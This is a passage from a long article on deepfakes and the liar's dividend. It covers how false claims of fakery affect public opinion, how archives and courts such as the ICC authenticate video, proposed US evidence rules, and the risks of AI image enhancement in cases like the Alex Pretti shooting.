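| November 2022, uncertainty | 0.24 | No clear gain |
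| November 2022, blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read the written report without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read one of the two false claims. The claims even helped politicians with voters from the opposing party.

It is less clear whether participants believed the denials. Only the last experiment asked whether the politician had really said the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44 per cent to about 35. Denials did not reduce general trust in the media compared with saying nothing. In one experiment, a fact-check shown after the denial removed the politician's gain, which had been small.

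The results for video are encouraging for people who film abuses, but they date from before most people could use AI video generators. Grohmann, Halle and Appel got a different result in early 2024 (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology.

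On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1, while those who read an apology rated both at about 3. The claim also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated. For one politician, the average rose from 3.3 to 4.1, where 4 meant "undecided". Such a claim might leave an editor or a minister unsure too.

However, an apology admits the offence, so some of the difference probably came from the confession itself. The study's own analysis supports this, as doubt about the video accounted for about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. The experiment had no group that saw no reply, so it cannot show whether denying a video works better than saying nothing.

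These experiments dealt with minor matters, such as an offensive remark or a slurred speech, and none used footage of a killing. The participants in Germany also had no stake in either politician. People whose own army is accused might hold to a denial more firmly, or might find it too cynical to accept.

### What people said during two wars

Studies of social media posts come closer to real conditions but offer less control. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, 2023) collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin. After removing spam, bare news links and posts in most languages other than English, they analysed the remaining 1,231.

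Sixty tweets labelled real media as fake, while only eleven correctly identified a deepfake. In 85 tweets, the fear of deepfakes had undermined trust in footage of the war. Many false accusations concerned a video in which Putin's hand appeared to pass through a microphone, an effect caused by a flaw in the recording.

The search terms limited the sample to people already talking about deepfakes, so the study cannot show how common such suspicion was. There were also few deepfakes of the war for people to identify correctly. The study excluded posts in Russian and Ukrainian, so it reveals almost nothing about the people living through the war.

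In Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed in July 2023 that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most popular comments on Ardol's post and found that 91 per cent distrusted the post and 2 per cent trusted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not imitate the speakers' local jargon, private jokes and overlapping voices.

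Another denial was much more successful. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the commander of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that AI had produced all evidence that he was alive. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47 per cent thought the video was false or were unsure.

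Mohamed attributes both results mainly to what people wanted to be true. Many commenters already despised Ardol, while Hemedti's enemies hoped he was dead. The explanation is plausible, but the most popular comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and commenters may be showing loyalty more than saying what they believe. The argument about overlapping voices was also sounder in 2023 than it would be now.

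### Answering an accusation

Suppose a spokesman for the militia says AI generated the video of the shooting at the Velin bridge. If the neighbour who filmed it still has the original file and agrees, the archive that holds the video should first publish the original beside the compressed copy that has been circulating. It should explain why the two files' hashes differ before the spokesman presents the difference as proof of tampering. If publication would endanger the neighbour, an independent examiner could inspect the original in private and report the result.

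Some fakes are easy to expose when the original is available. In 2018 somebody altered a picture of Emma González, who had survived a school shooting in Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Fact-checkers could quickly find the genuine image at its source, Chesney and Citron note, but many people believed the fake anyway.

The archive should then look for a second viewpoint. Suppose a woman on the opposite bank also filmed the shooting, and both videos contain three shots. The sound reaches the two phones at different moments, but if nobody moves, the gaps between shots are the same in both recordings. If both have gaps of 1.3 and 3.6 seconds, they probably recorded the same shots. Since a forger can now generate one invented scene from several angles, the archive also has to establish that the woman and the neighbour filmed independently.

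Next, the archive should publish its method and the uncertainty in its findings. It could say that the shooting took place between about 4:05 and 4:50 p.m., based on the shadows, and that the dead men were farmers, according to survivors and a cemetery register. It should also say that the first caption wrongly blamed government soldiers. The spokesman will probably find that error anyway, and will do more damage with it if the archive has not disclosed it.

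A detector's score is rarely worth using as the main argument in a statement defending real evidence. In March 2026, many people claimed that a genuine video of Netanyahu was AI-generated because a trick of the light seemed to give him six fingers. He posted another video from a coffee shop, holding up both hands. One detector rated the second video 96.9 per cent AI-generated, but other tools classified it as genuine, according to the Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026), an AFP report.

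Finally, the archive has to correct the claim where it is circulating, in the same language and on the same platform. A report on the archive's own website will mostly reach people who already trust it. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which people who had seen fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it. Some rumours also spread by word of mouth. Mohamed notes that false claims reach Sudanese households offline, while the corrections exist mainly online. A radio broadcast may therefore reach more of the people who heard the claim than an online post would.

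Speed matters too. An AI-generated video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views on X before a correction appeared beneath it. To answer an accusation within hours, an archive needs to have the original file, the permissions and a plain summary ready beforehand. It can also decide not to answer, because a public reply to an accusation that forty people have seen may spread it to thousands.

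No reply will satisfy everyone. After Netanyahu's coffee shop video, some viewers asked why his cup stayed full. When he posted a third video, with the American ambassador, others began comparing his ears with older pictures. An archive with few staff should write for undecided people and stop when it has answered their reasonable questions.

### Whether warnings make distrust worse

If Chesney and Citron are right that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, awareness campaigns may help the people they are meant to expose. Twomey and colleagues share this worry, citing an experiment in which training helped people identify deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9 per cent. In the feedback study that Jenkins and colleagues described, people also became more suspicious but no more accurate.

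Training does not always have this effect. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that analysts became better at telling real images from generated ones after training. Each analyst judged 80 images from a set that was roughly half real, so calling every image fake would not have helped. But intelligence analysts judge evidence as part of their job, and the images were portraits and group or candid shots of people, not scenes of destruction.

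Ukraine's experience suggests that a specific warning may be safer than a general one. Before the invasion, its government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. This told people what to look out for without casting doubt on every video from the war. In March 2022, hackers put such a video on a Ukrainian news site, and 36 tweets in the Cork sample said people had expected it. The video was crude and Zelensky quickly refuted it, so it is unclear how much the warning helped.

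Labels on individual fakes also have limits. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, in which deepfake videos still influenced viewers who had been explicitly warned that the videos were fake. One video appeared to show someone confessing to a crime.

If journalists call every deception a deepfake, people will overestimate what the technology is doing. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna reported receiving deepfake video calls from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. Twomey and colleagues think it more likely that the hoaxers stitched together clips from an old interview or altered only the lips. When a picture has a false caption or somebody has edited it, journalists should say so.

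### When doubt is reasonable

Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, told AFP that people should treat photographs, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". For an anonymous clip, this is sensible advice if it means asking who is making the claim, how they could know and whether anyone else confirms it. The advice would be harmful if people took it to mean that recordings are worthless.

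A reasonable doubt is about something specific, and evidence can resolve it. Viewers could reasonably doubt the Iranian government's photograph of the Minab cemetery until satellite images from an American company showed the same graves being dug. The people who questioned Netanyahu's fingers, then his cup, then his ears treated each answer as a reason for another accusation.

People can also have good reason to be suspicious but doubt the wrong thing. In May 2025 a video spread of people queuing and cheering for food at an aid site in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed, ran the site outside the UN system. Social media users said the video was AI-generated, but the forensic specialist Hany Farid found no sign of this.

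Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as propaganda meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. They cite accusations by human rights organisations that Israel used starvation as a weapon, and accusations that the foundation's operation had killed people who came for food. The foundation denied responsibility for such killings. The footage could be genuine and still mislead, because hungry people may cheer when food arrives whatever they think of those distributing it.

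Critics called the video AI-generated, a claim that Farid could refute by forensic examination, and his finding may have made the foundation's message look more credible than it was. They could instead have asked who filmed the queue, who chose the clip and what happened at the site on other days, questions that Farid could not have answered by examining the file.

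## Proving authenticity in court

A court could question people under oath about who filmed the food queue in Rafah, who chose the clip and what happened there on other days. Judges can also order a party to produce an original file, and lawyers for the other side can question the expert who examined it. But judges have to decide whether the person on trial was involved in a killing, which a newspaper can leave open, and even a genuine video of the killing may not show this.

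### How the International Criminal Court receives evidence

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Three judges hear each trial, without a jury. Article 69(4) of the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets them rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence. They consider its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something, and whether using it would make the trial unfair. The treaty has no separate rule for phone videos or fakes. Article 69(7) deals with evidence obtained by violating human rights, but Dashti, a legal scholar at the University of Tehran, points out that a manipulated file may involve no such violation.

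In many national courts, a judge decides whether to admit an exhibit before anyone may rely on it. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) explains that ICC judges usually let the parties submit their material and consider the admissibility criteria only at the end of the trial. This avoids a separate argument over each of several hundred files, but the parties may not learn until the judgment whether the judges doubted a video. By then a prosecutor can no longer look for a second recording, and a defence lawyer may have spent weeks attacking an exhibit that the judges never meant to use.

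Article 66 of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Article 67(1)(i) protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". Neither provision specifies who must show that a particular video is authentic. In practice, the party that presents the video explains where it came from, and the judges look more closely if the other side objects. The facts on which a conviction depends must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, but the authenticity of each exhibit need not be, so a video that is only probably genuine can still count when other evidence supports it.

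### What judges have decided

ICC judges have assessed video since the court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. They examined footage, among other evidence, to decide whether some of his fighters were children. In 2014 the appeal judges considered whether it was reasonable to judge age by appearance. Two later cases in which prosecutors relied on video never reached a contested trial. In 2017 judges issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, relying heavily on online videos that appeared to show him taking part in executions. He died before he could appear in court. Ahmad al-Mahdi, accused of destroying historic buildings in Timbuktu, Mali, pleaded guilty in 2016, so his lawyers did not challenge the video evidence.

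The 2024 judgment against Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz is more informative. He had worked for the Islamic police in Timbuktu while armed groups occupied the city in 2012 and 2013. His lawyers disputed the authenticity and integrity of some of the prosecution's videos, which nobody had formally authenticated. According to McDermott and colleagues, the judges still found the videos reliable. A witness recognised where some of them were filmed, and a geolocation expert independently identified the same likely places. Another expert used the metadata to establish when the files were last modified. Other, authenticated videos showed similar scenes.

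Each of these points would be weak alone. For example, a file's last-modified date is not the date of filming, and a film of actors could also show the right streets. The judges relied on the agreement between the points, as investigators do when they match a recording to maps, shadows and other people's footage. They explained their reasoning on these videos in a footnote to a very long judgment, so other lawyers can learn only a little from it about how much corroboration is enough.

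In July 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Édouard Ngaïssona, leaders of militias in the Central African Republic. The judges held that they could not attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without additional proof that the owner had sent them. Someone else could have known the password or used the phone. Even a perfect copy of the messages with an unbroken chain of custody would not show who sent them.

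In their 2025 judgment against Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Darfur, Sudan, the court's judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert because nobody had properly introduced the material lawyers put to him in cross-examination.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, gave the clearest ruling on an allegation of fakery in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. One exhibit was a photograph from the social media profile of a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, which investigators had used to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, from where artillery fired into Ukraine in 2014. Two versions existed, and only one showed the number 758 on a tank behind him. Russia argued that the discrepancy pointed to manipulation. It also noted a faint halo around the soldier and suggested that somebody might have cloned the whole column of tanks from one vehicle.

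Somebody had edited one of the pictures, but Just Security reports that the soldier himself had replaced his original profile picture with the version that lacked the number. The judges accepted this explanation in their November 2022 decision. They observed that, for the halo and the tanks, Russia had referred only to indications of "potential" fakery, which "falls quite significantly short of establishing that the photograph has been fabricated".

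The decision concerned a state's responsibility, so it does not bind the ICC, where an accused person has stronger protections. Its reasoning is still useful. Russia raised one specific objection, the missing number, and received a specific answer. Its other objections amounted to saying that a forger could have made the picture.

Judges heard arguments that a photograph could have been faked long before AI. In 1869, William Mumler, a Boston engraver, stood trial for fraud for selling portraits in which customers' dead relatives appeared as ghosts. Another photographer showed how Mumler could have done it by producing a picture he had faked of a client with Abraham Lincoln's ghost. The court acquitted Mumler. Vazquez Llorente (2024) concludes in *Deepfakes in the Dock* that even showing how easy forgery is may not prove that anyone edited a particular image.

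### Twelve judges on deepfakes

Between October 2022 and March 2025, McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 then in office and one recently retired. They spoke to eight in person and four by video call, and promised them anonymity. Two of the researchers separately sorted the transcripts into themes and compared the results. The court has 18 judges at a time, so the 12 are a large share of the bench, although several judges' terms ended during the interview period.

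Nine of the 12 already knew the word "deepfake". Two of the others said they had first come across it in the interview consent form. Several judges expected manipulated material to cause problems. One called the court "the prime target" for it. Another thought that people filming in Ukraine were far more technically capable than those who had filmed on phones in Timbuktu, so judges would have to be stricter.

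Yet the judges did not fear that defence lawyers would get genuine videos thrown out by calling them deepfakes. "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt," one said, adding that a lawyer would need a reasonable basis for alleging that somebody had tampered with a file. The judges also trusted lawyers not to submit material they knew to be fake and to challenge suspicious material from the other side. They would expect other evidence to support a video, and they already decide whether human witnesses are lying. Only one of the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility.

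These reasons are sensible, but two depend on conditions that may not hold. Even an honest lawyer can submit fabricated evidence if a source has deceived them. The other side can challenge a suspicious file only if it has the time and expertise to notice it. One judge imagined the eyeWitness project, whose app records footage for use in court, sending the prosecutor 1,000 of the 15,000 videos it holds. The defence would want to see the rest, which the prosecutor would not have. Even if the defence got them, it might lack the staff to watch them.

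The interviews may also have calmed the judges. One judge, who had read about deepfakes only that weekend, was worried, and the interviewers reassured the judge that a very convincing fake of the sort of video used in such trials would be rather difficult to make, especially if experts examined it. That advice quickly became outdated. The earliest interviews also took place before most people could use a video generator, and the judges were predicting how they would react to an argument that none of them had yet had to rule on at the ICC.

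The judges disagreed somewhat about the burden of proof. One thought that the party relying on a video must prove it is real, with support from testimony in court. Another objected that the court would waste time if it demanded a technical demonstration for every file, including videos the other side accepts. Both would probably ask for more evidence from a party whose video was seriously contested, so the practical difference concerns videos that nobody contests. The second judge's approach would let a fake through if an overworked defence team missed it, while requiring proof for every video would probably exclude genuine recordings whose makers are dead or in hiding.

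### What lawyers and jurors dispute instead

Authenticity is seldom the main dispute. Anne Hausknecht, one of the researchers who interviewed the judges, has studied national prosecutions of international crimes and found that defence lawyers challenge the relevance of user-generated evidence, and what it can reliably show about the guilt of the accused, much more often than its authenticity. One ICC judge described footage that clearly shows somebody flogging a man in the market at Timbuktu, but leaves it unclear who is doing it. A defence lawyer gains more by pointing to that gap than by calling the scene a fabrication, which the victim could contradict.

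Jurors seem to have similar priorities. TRUE, the Swansea University research project to which Hausknecht belongs, staged the mock trial over a video of an airstrike in Yemen. Jenkins and colleagues report that the jurors mostly discussed whether the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors were uneasy that the person who filmed the video could not testify. ICC judges also wanted to know who had made a video, and one called the identity of the source "the first port of call".

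That finding is awkward for people who document atrocities, because they are often safest if they stay anonymous. A single mock trial is limited evidence, but it suggests prosecutors who spend their whole budget on forensic tests may leave jurors' main question unanswered.

### The Caesar photographs

The "Caesar" collection of more than 53,000 photographs from Syria shows how investigators can authenticate a very large body of evidence when its source cannot safely appear in court. "Caesar" was the code name of a Syrian military police photographer who had recorded accidents and crime scenes before the war. From 2011 he and his colleagues photographed the bodies of people who had died in detention, which trucks brought to military hospitals in Damascus. He secretly copied the files, smuggled them out with a friend's help, and left Syria in August 2013.

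In January 2014 three former prosecutors from international tribunals published a report on the pictures. They had questioned Caesar over several days and judged him truthful, and forensic specialists had examined a sample of the pictures. But a London law firm had commissioned the report on behalf of Qatar, which backed the opponents of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. A year later Assad told the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that nobody knew who had taken the pictures or had verified them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could still fairly ask for checks by people not paid by Qatar.

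In most of the pictures, a card or strip of tape on or beside the body showed the prisoner's number, the number of the security branch that had held him, and usually a number that a doctor had assigned to the death. These numbers could be checked against one another and against the dates of the files, so a forger would have had to keep thousands of them consistent.

Human Rights Watch published its own investigation in December 2015. Its researchers matched a courtyard where many of the bodies lay to satellite images of a military hospital in the Mezzeh district of Damascus. They spoke to relatives who had recognised a body, and to former prisoners who had seen people die in the same detention centres. In this way they confirmed the stories of 27 of the dead. The FBI had examined 242 of the images and found no sign of manipulation.

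Human Rights Watch also corrected the 2014 report's estimate of about 11,000 dead prisoners. The report had assumed that nearly all of the roughly 55,000 pictures showed prisoners and that each body appeared in four or five. Human Rights Watch found that only 28,707 of the 53,275 images it received showed people who had apparently died in custody, and it counted at least 6,786 dead prisoners in them. The other images showed dead soldiers, crime scenes and similar subjects. The pictures were genuine, but the 2014 estimate was too high, which would have given Assad's defenders a better argument than the one he used.

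In 2017 a group that held the files gave German prosecutors a high-resolution set with the metadata, so examiners could work from images much closer to the originals than the copies in circulation. The set became evidence at the higher regional court in Koblenz, where the trial of two former members of Syria's intelligence services began in April 2020. The more senior defendant, Anwar Raslan, had headed investigations at a Damascus prison known as Branch 251.

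Caesar did not testify, because he was in hiding. The French journalist Garance Le Caisne, who had interviewed him at length for a book, told the court how he had worked and how the files had left Syria. Her account was second-hand, but other evidence supported it. Markus Rothschild, a forensic pathologist from Cologne, had studied nearly 27,000 of the pictures and described signs of starvation and beating that matched survivors' testimony about their treatment. A man who had worked at mass graves near Damascus testified that the bodies he saw there also bore numbers.

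In January 2022 the judges sentenced Raslan to life in prison for crimes against humanity. The photographs helped to show that killing in detention was systematic, which is an element of that crime. They could not show what Raslan had done in his own prison, so the court relied on dozens of survivors and former officials for that. Caesar publicly identified himself as Farid al-Madhan in February 2025, after Assad fell.

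The case is encouraging because authenticating the collection did not depend on any single check. But the conditions were favourable, since the files came from a state archive with its own numbering and investigators had more than six years before the trial to find relatives and witnesses. A forty-second clip from an unknown phone gives investigators far less to compare.

### A three-stage test for claims of fakery

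When Dashti wrote in 2026, no ICC chamber had yet decided a fully developed claim that an exhibit was AI-generated. Jenkins and colleagues, writing before the summer of 2025, had found no atrocity case in which the accused had used the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine evidence. Dashti expects such claims to become common, some justified and some opportunistic, and proposes a three-stage procedure for handling them.

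1. **Baseline showing.** The party that presents a file explains what it is, where it came from, and how people collected and stored it. A picture that merely illustrates the background needs little explanation, but a recording of a commander ordering a killing needs much more. The party must also disclose any content credentials, watermarks or AI processing it knows about.
2. **Specific objection.** A party that wants the judges to investigate further must give a concrete reason to doubt this particular file, such as conflicting versions, inconsistent metadata or a documented detector alert for one part of a video. It doesn't have to prove that the file is fake. The general observation that AI can make videos is not enough, and neither is the absence of a credential.
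3. **Proportionate review.** The judges choose a response that fits the importance of the file and the seriousness of the doubt. They might order the release of the original, hear an expert, ask for corroboration or give the file less weight. They would exclude it only in exceptional cases.

Suppose the ICC prosecutor charges the militia's commander with the shooting at the Velin bridge and presents the video, along with the neighbour's original file, the custody log that begins on 4 May, the match with the map and the estimate of the time from the shadows. If the commander's lawyer replies only that software can now generate such scenes, the judges move on. If the lawyer shows that the channel's owner lied about having filmed the video, the judges should look further, because the lie concerns the video's source. They could question the neighbour, with his identity hidden from the public,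 and compare the gaps between the shots with those in the woman's video from the opposite bank. The commander would probably then argue that he neither ordered the shooting nor could have prevented it, as defendants in such trials usually do.

#### Does this reverse the burden of proof?

Article 67(1)(i) forbids imposing on the accused any duty to rebut the prosecution's case. Dashti argues that the second stage can still require something of the accused, because it decides only whether the judges carry out an additional inquiry, not whether the accused is guilty. An accused who fails at this stage can still argue that the video deserves little weight, and the prosecutor must still prove the case. The second-stage requirement would also apply to prosecutors who call a defence exhibit fake.

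Dashti compares it with Rule 79 of the court's procedure, which requires the defence to give notice that it will rely on an alibi. Nobody takes that rule to mean that the accused must prove innocence. The comparison helps, but an accused person with an alibi knows the facts that support it, while one who says that a recording of his voice is a clone may know only that he never spoke those words. To say so convincingly, he may have to testify despite his right to silence. Dashti accepts that requiring expert evidence before the judges would consider the claim would come close to what the treaty forbids. He would also lower the threshold when the prosecutor holds the original file or the collection notes, so that nobody loses an argument for lack of documents the other side has kept.

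With those safeguards, the proposal seems compatible with the treaty, provided that judges accept modest reasons for an objection when a single recording is the main evidence against someone. If a conviction rests largely on one audio file, the prosecutor has to rule out a reasonable possibility of cloning anyway, even if the defence phrases its objection poorly.

#### Who pays for an objection

It takes almost no effort to claim that a file is fake, but disproving the claim can be slow and expensive. Suppose a prosecutor presents 300 videos and a defence lawyer spends an afternoon writing "possibly AI-generated" beside each one. If an expert needed two days to answer each objection, answering them all would take one person 600 working days, or more than two years. Requiring the lawyer to give a specific reason for doubting each video shifts some of that work to the lawyer.

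But it may move too much, because defence teams at international courts are often short of staff, and the organisations that collect recordings of atrocities mostly do so to support prosecutions. A small team may lack the software or original files needed to find a specific flaw in a good fake. As Dashti recognises, the victims' lawyers and local journalists who have to defend genuine recordings may have equally few resources.

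The list of acceptable reasons is also a problem because it includes missing original files, unexplained compression and a broken chain of custody. Almost every video that investigators copy from a social media platform has at least one of these defects, so a competent lawyer could pass the second stage when challenging most of these videos, and the test would screen out only the weakest objections. Judges could prevent this by asking how much more often the defect occurs in fakes than in genuine recordings. Platforms strip metadata from both, so missing metadata is weak grounds for suspicion, while two copies of a video that show different scenes would be much stronger grounds.

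Dashti concedes that the proposal would not reveal when real footage shows a staged event. Judges would have to discover the staging from witnesses and other evidence.

### The proposed American rules

The problem is harder in the United States because juries decide most serious criminal trials, and a judge has to choose what they may see. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party presenting an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A witness who was present can usually supply that. The committee of judges and lawyers that reviews the rules has been considering whether AI requires changes. Its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, set out two drafts in May. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes one as addressing evidence that openly comes from an AI system and the other as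 addressing evidence that may be a deepfake.

Draft Rule 707 covers openly AI-generated results that a party offers without an expert witness, such as a face-recognition match that an employee obtained by pressing a button. The party would have to show that the system is reliable, ordinarily through an expert. As worded, the rule would probably also cover a detector's result that a video is fake. That would be welcome, because such a result means little without the detector's false-alarm rate. The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Responses were mixed, and many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May the committee preferred a narrower text but decided to consult technical experts before publishing the rule again.

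Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims an item is a deepfake would have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it. If the party succeeded, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness vouching for the item would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because a convincing fake could deceive the witness too. Members of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on the draft over six meetings, according to the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), but they have not approved it. They intend to keep a finished text in reserve because changing the rules takes years.

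The arrangements compare as follows:

| | The party presenting the item must show | The party calling it fake must show | If the objection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC practice now | No fixed requirement | No fixed requirement, but a bare claim is unlikely to work | Judges weigh the item's reliability, usually at the end |
| Dashti's proposal | Its origin and handling, in proportion to its importance | A specific reason for doubt, without proof | Judges choose a response, from disclosure to exclusion |
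| US Rule 901 now | Enough for a jury to find it authentic | No fixed requirement | The jury usually decides how much to believe |
| Draft US Rule 901(c) | The same as now | Enough for a reasonable person to find fabrication | The judge excludes it unless it is more likely than not authentic |

The American draft requires more of the objector than Dashti does, and more of the party offering the evidence once the objection succeeds. That could make videos from a war harder to admit. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support a claim of fabrication. They include missing metadata, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody, and a genuine clip from a messaging app often has all three defects. American courts sometimes try cases about foreign atrocities, and under this draft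 a survivor's testimony that she filmed such a clip might not be enough to get it before the jury.

#### Where the proposals stand

The committee's main reason for waiting is that few courts have encountered the problem. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of the 931 who answered (1.6 per cent) had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Brinsa notes that most of the 15 had seen it only once. Fewer than half of the judges surveyed replied, and the survey excluded state courts, which hear most American cases.

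A survey of challenges also misses the fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa, a consultant who read the committee's papers, describes a case that one judge mentioned in answering the survey. Federal prosecutors in Texas indicted a person based on audiovisual recordings that an informant had fabricated. They later dropped the case, and the facts came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the public record doesn't suggest that a forensic examination exposed the recordings. The prosecutors had apparently believed their source, and the same could happen at the ICC, where judges trust lawyers.

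On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel that included Hany Farid and employees of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's Shira Anderson did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Brinsa points out that both company representatives have worked on content credentials or watermarks. They therefore have a professional interest in alternatives to detection, but their prediction may still be right. The committee has not adopted either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

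#### Deepfake claims that failed

American judges have dealt with unfounded deepfake claims under the existing rules. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, suggested that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022. Jenkins and colleagues report that a similar claim about an interview with Elon Musk was also unsuccessful in a lawsuit over the failure of a semi-autonomous Tesla.

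Furman cites two cases in which judges rejected attempts to raise general doubt about evidence. In 2019 a federal appeals court agreed that a defendant named Peterson could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in his own case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but a federal judge in New York then overturned the judgment.

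False claims of fakery have also reached American courts. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania wrongly accused Raffaella Spone of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. A rule requiring people to prove suspicions of fakery would protect someone in her position as well as a witness who filmed a crime.

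## Deciding whether a real image may be enhanced, coloured or anonymised

The draft American rules concern fabricated evidence, but many disputed images are genuine recordings that someone has deliberately altered, often with good intentions. An investigator may want to read a blurred number plate, a relative may want to see an old portrait in colour, and a filmmaker may have to hide a witness's face.

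### Ordinary processing and generative enhancement

Most photographs go through some processing before publication. Brightening raises the value of each pixel by a fixed rule, sharpening increases the differences between neighbouring pixels, and cropping discards the edges. Anyone who has the original file and the settings can repeat these steps and get the same picture. The result can still mislead, though. If an editor cropped the gunmen out of a frame of the Velin bridge video, every remaining pixel would be genuine, but viewers might think the victims had fallen by accident.

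To enlarge a picture, software has to add pixels. Forensic examiners use published formulas for this. The simplest, called nearest neighbour, copies each recorded pixel, so one pixel with a brightness of 120 becomes a block of four pixels of 120. Bicubic interpolation calculates the new values from nearby recorded pixels. These enlargements look blocky or soft because the camera recorded no finer detail.

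AI enhancement fills in missing detail with a generative model trained on many other pictures. Suppose a pixel with a brightness of 120 covers four points on a gunman's sleeve. All four could have had a brightness of 120, or they could have alternated between 40 and 200, which also averages 120, so the recording can't show whether the sleeve was plain or striped. The model draws a sharp version of whichever pattern is likely given its training pictures. If most armed men in those pictures wore a government badge, the software might put one on a militiaman's sleeve.

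*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, describes a 2024 mathematical study which proved that the more realistic a restored picture looks, the greater the minimum uncertainty about the real scene. A sharper picture can therefore be a worse record. The same tool may also give different results when run again on the same file. An examiner can use this as a test, since a detail that changes between runs came from the software, though one that stays the same might be either real or only the most likely pattern in the training data.

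### The phone in Alex Pretti's hand

On 24 January 2026 federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun. PBS's *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements* reports that bystanders' videos showed only a phone in his hands, and that an officer appeared to take a handgun from his waist area just before the first shot.

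One of the videos was grainy, and somebody used AI to turn a frame of it into a sharp picture of Pretti on his knees with a gun to his head. In it, the phone had become an ambiguous dark object in his right hand. Some people shared the picture to condemn the agents, while others said it proved that Pretti was drawing a weapon (Roley, 2026, *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations*). A retired American general was among those who shared it, and Google's tool found the company's SynthID watermark in the file (Briceño, 2026, *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*).

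The picture also showed a kneeling agent with no head, but it still spread. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor in a speech condemning the killing. Channels TV's *‘Misrepresent Reality’* (2026) quotes his office as saying that staff had not realised somebody had "slightly edited" the image. The change to the object in Pretti's hand covered only a small area, but the main dispute was whether he was holding a weapon.

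People also disputed why the agents opened fire. A Facebook user posted what he called an "AI enhanced video" of Pretti's gun going off by accident as an officer carried it away, which had supposedly startled the others into shooting. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) found that the software had added the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. The clip is therefore no evidence for the theory, though the added effects do not disprove it either.

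Enhancement can also lead people to accuse the wrong person. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in the same city earlier that month, users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask. Briceño reports that it produced the face of a different person.

### The Puloka ruling

A court in Washington State had already considered how jurors should treat such images. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting. He said he had fired in self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show jurors an enhanced version of a bystander's ten-second phone video. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, they said it would show him trying to calm the confrontation.

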